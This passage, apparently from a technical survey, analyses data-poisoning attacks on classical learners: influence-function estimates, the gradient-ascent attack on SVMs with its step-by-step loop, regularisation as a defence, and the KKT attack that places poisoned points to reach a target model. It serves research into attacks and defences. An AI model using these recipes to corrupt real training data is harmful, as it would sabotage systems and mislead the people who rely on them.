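Let $S=\sum x^2$ over the clean examples, so that $\sum xy=S\hat\theta$. After the attacker adds $(x,y)$, the new slope is $(S\hat\theta+xy)/(S+x^2)$. Subtracting the old slope gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}-\hat\theta=\frac{x\,(y-\hat\theta x)}{S+x^2}.$$

The term in brackets is the residual, the amount by which the clean model misses the new point. A point on the fitted line has a residual of zero and does not change the fit, however far it is from the other data. For $(3,-3)$ the residual is $-6$, and the slope changes by $-18/19$.

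The sum $S$ grows with the amount of clean data, and a larger $S$ reduces the injected point's effect on the slope. The feature $x$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so moving the point farther out helps the attacker only up to a point. If the response is fixed and $x$ grows without limit, the change tends to $-\hat\theta$, so the slope tends to zero. The change is unbounded if the response can grow too.

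The same argument works with many features and a penalty. A ridge regression learner minimises $\sum(y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, and the solution satisfies $A\hat\theta=\sum x_iy_i$, where $A=\sum x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I$. A new point changes $A$ to $A+xx^\top$. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it acts along a single direction, and the Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of such a sum without a fresh inversion. The result is

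$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}-\hat\theta=\frac{A^{-1}x\,(y-\hat\theta^\top x)}{1+q},\qquad q=x^\top A^{-1}x .$$

With one feature and no penalty, $A=S$ and this reduces to the earlier formula.

The injected point's features $x$ determine the line along which the parameters move, which has direction $A^{-1}x$. The label affects only how far and which way they move along that line. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ shrinks the components of $x$ along directions in which the clean data vary a lot, so the model is easiest to move in directions in which they vary little.

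Suppose, for example, that $A$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and that the clean weights are $(1,0)$, which makes the decision boundary vertical. Adding a point at $(1,0)$ with label $-1$ changes the weights to $(0.98,0)$ but doesn't move the boundary. Adding a point at $(0,1)$ with the same label instead changes the weights to $(1,-0.5)$, which tilts the boundary by about 27 degrees. The first point is harmless even though it is as far from the origin as the second and the clean model fits it worse.

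### Influence functions

Most learners have no such formula, because their loss is not quadratic. The influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, is a general approximation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into wide use in machine learning.

The idea is to add the point gradually. Let $F(\theta)$ be the learner's total objective on the clean data, including any penalty, and let $\hat\theta_\tau$ minimise $F(\theta)+\tau\,\ell(z,\theta)$, where $z$ is the new point. At $\tau=0$ the point is absent, and at $\tau=1$ it counts as much as any other example. For a smooth, strictly convex objective, the stationarity condition is

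$$\nabla F(\hat\theta_\tau)+\tau\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\tau)=0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\tau$ gives

$$\big[\nabla^2F(\hat\theta_\tau)+\tau\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta_\tau)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\tau}{d\tau}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\tau)=0 .$$

At $\tau=0$ the second term in the square brackets disappears. Writing $H=\nabla^2F(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the objective curves, the influence function is

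$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\tau}{d\tau}\bigg|_{\tau=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

To estimate the effect of adding the whole point, the analyst assumes that the parameters keep moving at this initial rate until $\tau=1$.

For logistic regression, Koh and Liang write out what this implies for the loss at a test point $(x_t,y_t)$. The estimated change from adding $(x,y)$ is

$$-\,y_t\,y\;\sigma(-m_t)\,\sigma(-m)\;x_t^\top H^{-1}x ,$$

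where $m_t$ and $m$ are the clean model's margins on the two points and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Because of the factor $\sigma(-m)$, the points that the model fits worst have the most influence. The inverse Hessian plays the part of $A^{-1}$ in ridge regression.

### Where the approximation fails

For squared loss, the influence function is $A^{-1}x(y-\hat\theta^\top x)$, which is the exact update without the division by $1+q$. The table compares the two on the ten clean points.

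| Added point | $q$ | True slope | Slope predicted by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| $(3,-3)$ | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| $(4,-4)$ | 1.6 | −0.23 | −2.20 |
| $(11,-1)$ | 12.1 | −0.01 | −12.20 |

The estimate is good for a point that resembles the clean data, but for $(3,-3)$ it wrongly predicts that the attack reverses every label. The initial rate of change ignores the $x^2$ that the new point adds to the denominator once it is in the training set. Statisticians measure this effect by leverage, $h=q/(1+q)$, which in the one-feature case is the new point's share of the total $x^2$. The leverage of $(3,-3)$ is $9/19$, or 0.47.

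The error has the opposite sign when a point is removed. If a defender starts from the poisoned slope of 0.05 and deletes $(3,-3)$, the influence function gives an estimated rise of 0.50, but the slope actually rises by 0.95. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, for least squares, the exact effect of a deletion is the influence estimate divided by $1-h$. They also prove that, in some datasets, ranking points by influence fails to identify the single most influential one, although other authors had treated influence functions as accurate for linear models.

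An attacker who relies on influence functions will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of an extreme injected point, and a defender will tend to underestimate the benefit of removing it. To test the defender's estimate, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, added a mislabelled image to a training set of trucks and cars and fitted a logistic regression. They then compared the predicted effect of deleting the image with the effect of refitting without it. The influence function usually predicted too small a change. Dividing its predictions by $1-h$ brought them much closer to the actual changes.

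The same pattern held in five image, text and audio tasks when between 0.1% and 5% of the training data was deleted. It was strongest when the number of features was close to or above the number of examples, since each example then has high leverage. A strong penalty made the two estimates agree.

A defender who tests points one at a time can miss a cluster of identical poisoned points, even with exact calculations. Suppose the attacker adds $(3,-3)$ three times, which lowers the slope to $-0.46$. Deleting one copy raises the slope by only 0.17 and leaves every prediction wrong, while deleting all three raises it by 1.46, more than eight times as much. Hu and colleagues prove that the joint effect of $c$ identical points is always more than $c$ times the effect of one, and that the ratio has no upper limit.

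### One Newton step

Dividing by $1+q$ is equivalent to taking one step of Newton's method, which approximates the new objective by a quadratic and moves to the minimum of that quadratic. The Hessian used in the step includes the new point. For least squares the objective is already quadratic, so the step is exact. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces this result to a 1981 paper by the statistician Daryl Pregibon. According to *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), the Newton and influence estimates of a deletion's effect differ by the factor $1/(1-h)$ in logistic regression as well, where the leverage $h$ is weighted by the curvature of the point's loss.

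For logistic regression, the Newton step is only approximate and can be inaccurate for an injected outlier. Fitting the same ten clean points with total logistic loss plus $\tfrac12\theta^2$ gives a slope of 1.63. Adding $(3,-1)$ lowers the slope to 0.69. The influence function predicts 0.38 and the Newton step 0.41, so the Newton correction removes little of the error. Logistic loss is almost linear at a badly misclassified point, so the injected point adds hardly any curvature at the starting slope. Most of the resistance comes later, as the slope falls and the clean points move into the curved part of their loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins likewise attribute any remaining error in the Newton step to changes in the Hessian away from the starting fit.

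Flipping a label is an exception. In least squares, the flip does not change $A$, so the influence estimate is exact. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) studies rankings fitted by a form of logistic regression and finds that the Newton correction also disappears for flips in that setting.

### The gradient an attacker follows

To find the best place for a poisoned point, an attacker can add the point to the training set, train the model, and calculate how the fitted parameters would change if the point moved slightly. This avoids the long extrapolation from a model trained without the point to one trained with it. Since the point is already in the training set, the Hessian includes its leverage.

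Let $(x_c,y_c)$ be the poisoned point and let $H_p$ be the Hessian of the full objective, poison included, at the poisoned fit $\hat\theta$. The stationarity condition must still hold after a small move. Differentiating it with respect to $x_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x_c}=-H_p^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_c,y_c;\hat\theta).$$

This is the implicit function theorem that Mei and Zhu apply to edited records. If $V(\theta)$ is the loss on a validation set, a collection of clean examples that the attacker keeps aside to measure damage, the chain rule gives

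$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_c}=-\nabla V(\hat\theta)^\top H_p^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_c,y_c;\hat\theta).$$

The expression can be read from right to left. Moving the point changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters, the inverse Hessian converts that change into a shift in the fitted parameters, and the gradient of $V$ converts the shift into damage.

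The formula can be checked on the ten clean points, with squared loss and the poisoned point at $(3,-1)$. The fitted slope is 0.37 and the clean loss is 3.99. The slope changes by $-0.169$ per unit of $x_c$ and the clean loss by $-12.6$ per unit of slope, so the gradient is their product, 2.13. Moving the point to $x=3.1$ should therefore raise the clean loss by 0.213, and the actual rise is 0.212.

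With $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by solving the linear system $H_ps=\nabla V$ with an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The same solution $s$ works for every poisoned point. If training stops before reaching a minimum, the stationarity condition does not hold, and an attacker can instead differentiate through the training steps.

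### Tests on images of dogs and fish

Koh and Liang used this gradient in a targeted attack on a classifier that distinguishes photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. The model was Inception, an existing image network, with every layer frozen except the last, so training amounted to logistic regression on the network's features. They altered the pixels of existing training images instead of injecting new points, and kept the changes so small that each altered image rounded to the same 8-bit values as the original. They repeated this step 100 times, retraining the model after each one.

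The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang then ran a separate attack for each of those 591 images. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction in 57% of the attacks, altering two flipped it in 77%, and altering ten flipped it in all but one. Because each test image was attacked separately, these figures do not describe a single poisoned model that gets most images wrong.

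The rank-one formula helps explain how such small changes had such large effects. The altered images moved in directions in which the training features vary little, where the rest of the data only weakly constrain the fitted parameters. Changes that were tiny in pixels were large in feature space, comparable to the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, so a defender who looks at the features could notice them. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the number of training examples grows. They found that ambiguous or mislabelled images made the best starting points, as the factor $\sigma(-m)$ would predict.

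### Support vector machines

The derivation above does not work for the hinge loss, which consists of two straight pieces. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved the problem by tracking which examples lie on which piece.

Their SVM minimises $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2+C\sum_i\max(0,1-m_i)$, where a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. The solution is a weighted sum of training examples,

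$$w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C ,$$

and the KKT conditions sort the examples into three sets by margin:

| Set | Margin $m_i$ | Weight $\alpha_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | above 1 | 0 |
| Margin points | exactly 1 | between 0 and $C$ |
| Error points | below 1 | $C$ |

A reserve point has no effect on the boundary. An error point has the maximum weight in determining the boundary, even if it is on the correct side with a margin between 0 and 1.

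Now suppose the attacker moves an error point $x_c$ slightly, and that no example changes sets. The reserve weights stay at 0 and the error weights stay at $C$. Only the weights of the margin points and the bias $b$ can adjust, and they must do so in a way that keeps every margin point at a margin of exactly 1. Let the subscript $s$ stand for the margin points, and let $Q_{ij}=y_iy_j\,x_i^\top x_j$. Differentiating the conditions with respect to one feature $u$ of the poisoned point gives a linear system:

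$$\begin{bmatrix}0&y_s^\top\\ y_s&Q_{ss}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial u\\ \partial\alpha_s/\partial u\end{bmatrix}=-\,\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial u\end{bmatrix}.$$

The top row requires the weighted labels to sum to zero, and each of the other rows keeps one margin point on the margin. The system has one more equation than there are margin points, so it is much smaller than the training set when few examples lie on the margin.

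Solving it gives the change in $\alpha_s$ and $b$, and from these the change in the margin of each validation example $k$:

$$\frac{\partial m_k}{\partial u}=Q_{ks}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial u}+\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u}+y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}.$$

The gradient of the validation hinge loss is minus the sum of these changes over the validation examples with margins below 1. The other examples contribute nothing because their hinge loss is zero.

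Suppose five clean examples lie at $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, five lie at $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, and $C=1$. The attacker adds a point at $(1,u)$ with label $-1$. While $u$ is between 0 and 1.41, the added point is an error point with $\alpha_c=1$, and the solution is $w=(1,-u)$ with $b=0$. Raising $u$ from 0 to 1 therefore tilts the boundary by 45 degrees. The ten clean examples keep a margin of exactly 1 throughout, but new examples that vary in the second feature could fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

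At $u=1.41$ the poisoned point reaches a margin of 1 and joins the margin points. As $u$ increases further, the point's weight falls, the second coefficient becomes $-2/u$, and the tilt shrinks. An attacker who computed the gradient at $u=1.3$ and moved the point straight to $u=2$ would expect a coefficient of $-2$ but get $-1$. The gradient is valid only until some example changes sets, so the attack takes many small steps.

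In the example, moving the poisoned point along the first feature leaves the first coefficient at 1, because the margin points adjust and cancel the movement. An attacker who treats the second derivative of the hinge loss as zero would wrongly predict that the coefficient changes one for one with the point's position. Koh and Liang found the same kind of error in an SVM trained on handwritten digits, where influence estimates based on the raw hinge loss were far too large. When they replaced the kink in the loss with a narrow curve, $t\log(1+e^{(1-m)/t})$, with $t=0.001$, the predicted effects of deleting points had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects. They regard their attack as mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov and of Mei and Zhu, apart from such differences in the loss.

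### The ascent loop

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov turn the gradient into an attack as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from one class and flip its label. This is the starting position of the poisoned point, and its label never changes again.
3. Update the SVM to include the point in its current position.
4. Solve the linear system and compute the gradient of the validation loss.
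5. Move the point a small fixed distance in the direction of the gradient.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the validation loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

The poisoned point's starting position matters because, if the SVM comes to classify the point with a margin above 1, the point joins the reserve set, its weight drops to zero, and the gradient vanishes. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep rising as the point moves away from the data, so the attacker has to keep each of the point's features within a fixed range.

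The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries, which replace the inner product $x_i^\top x_j$ with another similarity measure, called a kernel. Only the derivatives of $Q$ change. In a test with two features, 25 training examples per class and a linear SVM, the poisoned point moved to a corner of the permitted box. With a Gaussian kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the loss, which also happened to have the highest classification error in the area examined.

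### One poisoned digit

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images of 784 pixels each. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs with $C=1$ to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500. They measured the final error on all the MNIST test images of the two digits, about 2,000 for each pair.

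In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts from a mislabelled copy, so the lower figures already include the effect of the flipped label, and the rise came from moving the features. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, a rise of at least 10 points is also far above Suya and colleagues' threshold for an effective attack. The altered images are blurred mixtures of the two digits. The foot of a mislabelled 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, and a mislabelled 4 gains a faint oval like a 0.

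*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) reports that each of these runs was the best of five attempts from different starting points, so they are not typical. An attacker who knows the training data can also make five attempts, so the result fairly shows what one point can do, but it is weaker evidence about the average attempt. A second experiment added points one after another without restarts and averaged the results over random training sets. In that experiment, the attacker had to add points amounting to 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error.

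The second experiment's results also varied widely from run to run, which the 2012 paper attributes to the small training and validation sets. The size of the training set probably also affects the average damage. With 784 pixels and only 100 images, the clean data leave the model almost unconstrained in many directions, so a single point can easily move it along them.

### The same gradient on larger datasets

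Koh and colleagues later used the gradient against larger training sets protected by filters, moving the poisoned points back into the feasible set after every step. They smoothed the hinge loss as Koh and Liang had, and placed all the poison in copies of two points, one for each label. The test error of the SVM trained on the Enron spam data rose from 3% on clean data to 13% with $\varepsilon=1\%$. On the dog and fish images, the error rose from 1% to 5%.

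With the slab filter in place, the attack had no appreciable effect on 13,007 images of ones and sevens. Without the filter, $\varepsilon=1\%$, or about 130 poisoned images, raised the error from 0.7% to 4%. These images did less damage than the single image in the 2012 runs. The number of clean examples may explain the difference, but so may the penalties and filters, which also differ between the two studies.

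An earlier version of the attack, which lacked the smoothing, the shared locations and the better way of rounding word counts to whole numbers, never raised the error on the Enron data above 10%. The improved version could still get stuck at poor local optima. It was also too slow to run on a dataset of film reviews with 89,527 features, because each step requires solving a linear system and projecting the points back into the feasible set.

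For the gradient method, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also make two assumptions that can be hard to meet in practice: that the attacker chooses the poisoned point's label, and that the attacker can produce a real object with the computed features. The first is false when users or trusted annotators assign the labels. The second is easy to meet for an image, whose features are its pixels, but much harder for an email, because the attacker has to write a message with the required word counts.

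## How regularisation changes the damage

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, has so far been a fixed part of the learner's problem. Raising its strength $\lambda$ may help defend against poisoning, because a stronger penalty limits how far a few examples can move the fitted model. Researchers disagree about whether it also limits the number of mistakes the model makes.

### A bound on how far the parameters move

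Let $F(\theta)$ be the average loss on the $n$ clean examples plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, for a linear model without a bias, and let $\hat\theta_c$ be its minimiser. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points, and each adds $1/n$ of its loss to the objective. The new gradient is zero at the poisoned fit $\hat\theta_p$, so

$$\nabla F(\hat\theta_p)=-\frac1n\sum_{z\in D_p}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_p).$$

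If no poisoned point's loss gradient has a norm above $G$, the right-hand side has a norm of at most $\varepsilon G$. Because $F$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex, its gradient grows by at least $\lambda$ for every unit of distance from $\hat\theta_c$, where it is zero. Therefore

$$\lambda\lVert\hat\theta_p-\hat\theta_c\rVert_2\le\lVert\nabla F(\hat\theta_p)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\hat\theta_p-\hat\theta_c\rVert_2\le\frac{\varepsilon G}{\lambda}.$$

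If the attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, removing the old examples also moves the model, so the bound doubles. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) gives a bound of $2G/(m\lambda)$ for one replaced example out of $m$.

For hinge and logistic loss, the gradient's norm never exceeds the length of the feature vector $x$. $G$ is then the length of the longest vector in the feasible set, so a filter that removes distant points also tightens the bound. Squared loss has no such constant, because its gradient grows with the residual.

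Suppose the features have length at most 1 and $\varepsilon=3\%$. With $\lambda=0.09$, the parameters can move by at most 0.33, and with $\lambda=0.9$ by at most 0.033. The bound depends on the poisoned fraction but not on the number of clean examples. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, cite experiments in which the same fraction did less damage to a larger training set, an effect the bound does not predict.

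The bound also implies that, if $G$ applies to the test examples too, the loss on any of them changes by at most $\varepsilon G^2/\lambda$. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform stability, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves a version for losses that are themselves strongly convex.

### Why a small movement can reverse the boundary

Stronger penalties also shrink the clean model's weights. Dividing every weight by ten changes no prediction, but the boundary then turns just as far when the weights move a tenth as much. If the clean weights have norm $\lVert w\rVert_2$, a movement of size $r<\lVert w\rVert_2$ can turn the boundary by at most $\arcsin(r/\lVert w\rVert_2)$. Once $r$ exceeds $\lVert w\rVert_2$, the boundary can reverse.

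If $G$ also bounds the norm of the loss gradient on the clean examples, the stationarity condition for the clean model gives $\lVert\hat\theta_c\rVert_2\le G/\lambda$. The bound on how far poisoning can move the weights is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the bound on the weights themselves, and raising $\lambda$ lowers both bounds by the same factor.

In the following example, 50 clean points lie at $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and 50 at $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. The attacker adds 20 points at $(6,2)$ with label $-1$, and the learner uses hinge loss.

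| $\lambda$ | Clean weights | Poisoned weights | Movement | Bound | Clean examples wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (1, 0) | (1, −3.5) | 3.50 | 25.3 | 0% |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.35, −1.55) | 1.68 | 6.32 | 0% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−0.05, −0.35) | 1.11 | 1.26 | 100% |
| 10 | (0.1, 0) | (−0.02, −0.04) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 100% |

With a weak penalty, the learner can put a large negative weight on the second feature, which fits the poisoned points and leaves the clean margins at 1. With a strong penalty, a weight that large would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so the learner instead lowers the first weight, which turns negative once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/3$. The parameters move about 28 times as far at $\lambda=0.05$ as at $\lambda=10$, but only the movement at $\lambda=10$ causes mistakes.

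The weak penalty's success here depends on the clean data and on where the attacker puts the 20 points. At $\lambda=0.05$ the boundary tilts by 74 degrees, which is harmless only because the second feature is zero in all the clean data. An attacker who expected a weak penalty could instead put the points at $(6,0)$, where the second feature doesn't help fit them. The fitted model would then misclassify every clean example, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

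A stronger penalty can also help. Suppose the attacker instead adds two points at $(0,0.5)$ with label $-1$. With $\lambda=0.001$ the weights become $(1,-2)$ and the boundary tilts by 63 degrees. With $\lambda=0.1$ they become $(1,-0.1)$ and the tilt is only 6 degrees, so new examples that vary in the second feature are much less likely to be misclassified. The clean data contain no information about that feature, and the penalty keeps its weight small. At $\lambda=1$ the tilt is 0.6 degrees. Above that value, both weights shrink in proportion, so the boundary stays where it is and a stronger penalty gives no further benefit.

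### Stronger penalties on spam data

Koh and colleagues observed the harmful effect on the Enron spam data. They varied the SVM's $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9 but kept the poisoned points they had designed for $\lambda=0.09$. They had chosen that value by cross-validation on clean data, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

With the sphere filter, test error generally rose with the regularisation penalty $\lambda$. The filter uses only the points' positions, so the same poisoned points reached training at every $\lambda$, and the change in error came entirely from the fitted model. Some attacks depended on the penalty more than others. At $\lambda=0.009$, the gradient attack produced a test error below 10%, while an attack that steers the learner towards a target model still produced 22%.

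Koh and colleagues conclude that their attacks do not exploit overfitting, because if they did, a stronger penalty should have reduced the damage. They argue that a heavily penalised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points well, and that its poor fit to the clean points raises the test error. The example with 20 points at $(6,2)$ shows the same effect. They suggest that defenders may want weaker penalties than they would otherwise choose.

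A partial exception was a filter that trains a model on all the data and then discards the examples with the highest loss. A stronger penalty could make this filter more effective by changing the model enough to expose poisoned points that the filter had previously missed. Even then, one attack at first did more damage as $\lambda$ rose above 0.09, perhaps because it kept the loss of its points well below the filter's threshold.

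Part of the rise in error may come from the penalty itself, because a strong penalty can make even a clean model less accurate. Measuring the effect of poisoning therefore requires subtracting the clean model's error at the same $\lambda$. The attacker designed the points for an outdated value of $\lambda$, which may explain why the gradient attack was weaker at $\lambda = 0.009$. This mismatch cannot explain the rise above $\lambda = 0.09$, because an attacker who redesigned the points for the stronger penalty should do at least as much damage.

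### Choosing the penalty during the attack

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that holding the regularisation parameter $\lambda$ fixed overstates the damage from poisoning, because a learner who tunes $\lambda$ would pick a different value once the data contained poison. They mainly criticise *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), in which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found linear classifiers very vulnerable under several kinds of penalty.

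$\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the learner chooses separately from the weights. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the learner has a small trusted validation set $D_{\text{val}}$ and chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the loss on it. The attacker knows this set too and tries to maximise the same loss:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\ L(D_{\text{val}},\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\Big\{L(D_c\cup D_p,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2\Big\}.$$

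The hyperparameter and the poisoned points are variables of the outer problem, and the weights are variables of the inner problem. In the papers, the regularisation strength is $e^{\lambda}$, which keeps it positive, while here it is $\lambda$ itself.

As written, the formula assumes that the learner chooses $\lambda$ before the attacker acts. If the learner instead tunes $\lambda$ on data that already contain the poison, the learner moves second, which cannot raise the worst-case loss and may lower it. The algorithm does not enforce either order. It resembles the ascent loop used against SVMs, except that each round also changes $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers the validation loss.

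The implicit gradients used for poisoned features also work for the penalty. With $V$ the validation loss and $H_p$ the Hessian of the full training objective,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\lambda}=-\nabla V(\hat\theta)^\top H_p^{-1}\hat\theta .$$

If shrinking the weights would lower the validation loss, the derivative is negative and $\lambda$ rises. The team estimated both gradients by differentiating through a limited number of training steps. The method finds at best a saddle point, so it is not guaranteed to find the worst attack.

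In a small test, an attacker added one point inside a box to a training set of 16 points per class. Without a penalty, that point turned the boundary of a logistic regression considerably, but with a penalty strength of $\lambda = 20$ the boundary barely moved. The best $\lambda$ was much larger when the point lay where it could do the most damage.

### Fixed and learned penalties on images

The 2020 experiments used 512 training images, 171 trusted images and up to 85 poisoned points. One model was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained to tell dogs from fish using features from the Inception network. With a very weak fixed penalty, its test error rose to 12% when poisoned points made up 16.6% of the training set. With a strong fixed penalty, the error stayed fairly stable. With a learned penalty, it rose moderately and levelled off at a poisoned fraction of about 10%. Without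 poison, the learned penalty gave the lowest error of the three.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, ran a larger version with 5,000 training images. The tasks were to separate handwritten zeros from eights, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. The trusted sets had 500 images for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, a poisoned share of 35%, or $\varepsilon\approx54\%$. The results for logistic regression, averaged over ten random splits, followed a common pattern:

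| Penalty | Test error without poison | Test error with poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed by cross-validation on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed at a large value | Higher, especially for aeroplanes and frogs | Rises moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set | Similar to no penalty | Rises moderately, and ends near the large fixed penalty |

The learned $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poisoned data and then levelled off. An $L_1$ penalty, which applies to the absolute values of the weights, reduced the damage about as much as the quadratic one. Neural networks with two hidden layers gave similar results, though regularisation made more difference for them than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to reshape the decision boundary. The learned penalties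 rose fastest in the later layers, but setting a separate penalty for each layer gave nearly the same error as using one for the whole network.

This defence needs a trusted set because ordinary cross-validation on the poisoned data would put poisoned points in both the training and the scoring parts, so it could favour a $\lambda$ that fits the poison. But a larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker also used it to design the poison. With a learned quadratic penalty, smaller trusted sets gave lower errors on the digits and clothes, while larger ones did better on aeroplanes and frogs.

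Koh and colleagues observe that a defender with enough trusted data could train on those data alone and avoid the poison. A stricter test of the learned penalty would therefore compare it with a model trained only on the 500 or 1,000 trusted images.

### How much the assumptions explain

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say their results cannot be compared directly with those of Koh and colleagues because the threat models differ. They interpret the earlier finding as evidence that stronger penalties can make outlier detectors less effective. That interpretation does not fit the result with the sphere filter, which let the same poisoned points through at every $\lambda$.

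Learning $\lambda$ does not explain the disagreement either. In the image experiments, a large fixed penalty also reduced the damage, whereas on the Enron data a larger fixed penalty increased it. Learning $\lambda$ on trusted data mainly helps a model avoid the drawbacks of a strong penalty when there is no attack.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed a new attack for each penalty, while Koh and colleagues reused theirs across penalties. Redesigning the poisoned points might remove some of the apparent benefit of weak penalties on the Enron data, but it should not reduce the damage at strong ones. If the gradient method finds poorer attacks when the penalty is strong, the image results will make the model look more robust than it is.

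The studies also differ in their filters and poisoning budgets. The image attacks only had to keep pixel values within their permitted range, and the smallest attack in the 2023 experiments replaced 7% of the training set. Koh and colleagues used at most 3% poison, designed to pass several filters. An unfiltered attacker can push a model along directions that the clean data barely constrain, where a penalty helps most. A filter may leave mainly points that compete with the clean data for the same weights, as in the example at $(6,2)$. This would reconcile the findings, but neither group tested it directly.

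The data and models may matter too, since one group trained SVMs on word counts and the other trained logistic regressions and neural networks on images. The values of $\lambda$ are also hard to compare, because the effect of a given value depends on the scale of the features and on whether the learner sums or averages the losses. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could run the attacks on both kinds of data with and without filters, redesign the poison for every $\lambda$, and subtract the clean model's error each time.

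## Choosing the wrong model first, then the data that produce it

The gradient attack is slow and can stop at a poor local optimum. Mei and Zhu claimed that their SVM attack avoids poor local optima because its objective is convex, but Steinhardt and colleagues report that Mei and Zhu later told them this was incorrect.

An attacker can avoid differentiating through training by first picking a target model that makes many mistakes, then finding data that lead the learner to it. Mei and Zhu also started from a target, but they searched for the data by following gradients through the learner. Koh and colleagues found a much faster way to do the second step.

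### The cancellation condition

Suppose the learner minimises

$$\frac1n L(D_c,\theta)+\frac1n L(D_p,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

With a convex loss and a positive $\lambda$, the stationarity condition means that the learner ends up with the target $\theta^*$ exactly when

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{z\in D_p}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad v=\frac1n\nabla L(D_c,\theta^*)+\lambda\theta^* .$$

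The vector $v$ depends only on the clean data and the target model, so the attacker computes it once. The attacker then only has to find feasible points whose gradients cancel $v$, which requires neither retraining the model nor computing an inverse Hessian.

The hinge loss makes the condition especially simple. A poisoned point with a margin below 1 under the target has the gradient $-yx$, and a point with a margin above 1 has a gradient of zero. If the attacker places $\varepsilon_+n$ copies of a point $x_+$ with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon_-n$ copies of a point $x_-$ with label $-1$, the gradients cancel when $v=\varepsilon_+x_+-\varepsilon_-x_-$. An exact solution may not exist, so Koh and colleagues minimise the mismatch,

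$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\ \lVert v-\varepsilon_+x_++\varepsilon_-x_-\rVert_2^2 ,$$

while requiring both points to be feasible and to have margins of at most 1 under the target. They call this the KKT attack. For a fixed split between the two labels the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds its global minimum. They tried seven splits for each target and kept the one that produced the highest test error.

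### Why two distinct points are enough

The KKT attack uses only two locations, one for each label. Koh and colleagues prove that if an attacker can lead a binary SVM or logistic regression to some model with $k$ poisoned points, then at most $k$ points at two such locations lead it to the same model. The result assumes that the feasible set is fixed and that the part of it belonging to each label is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

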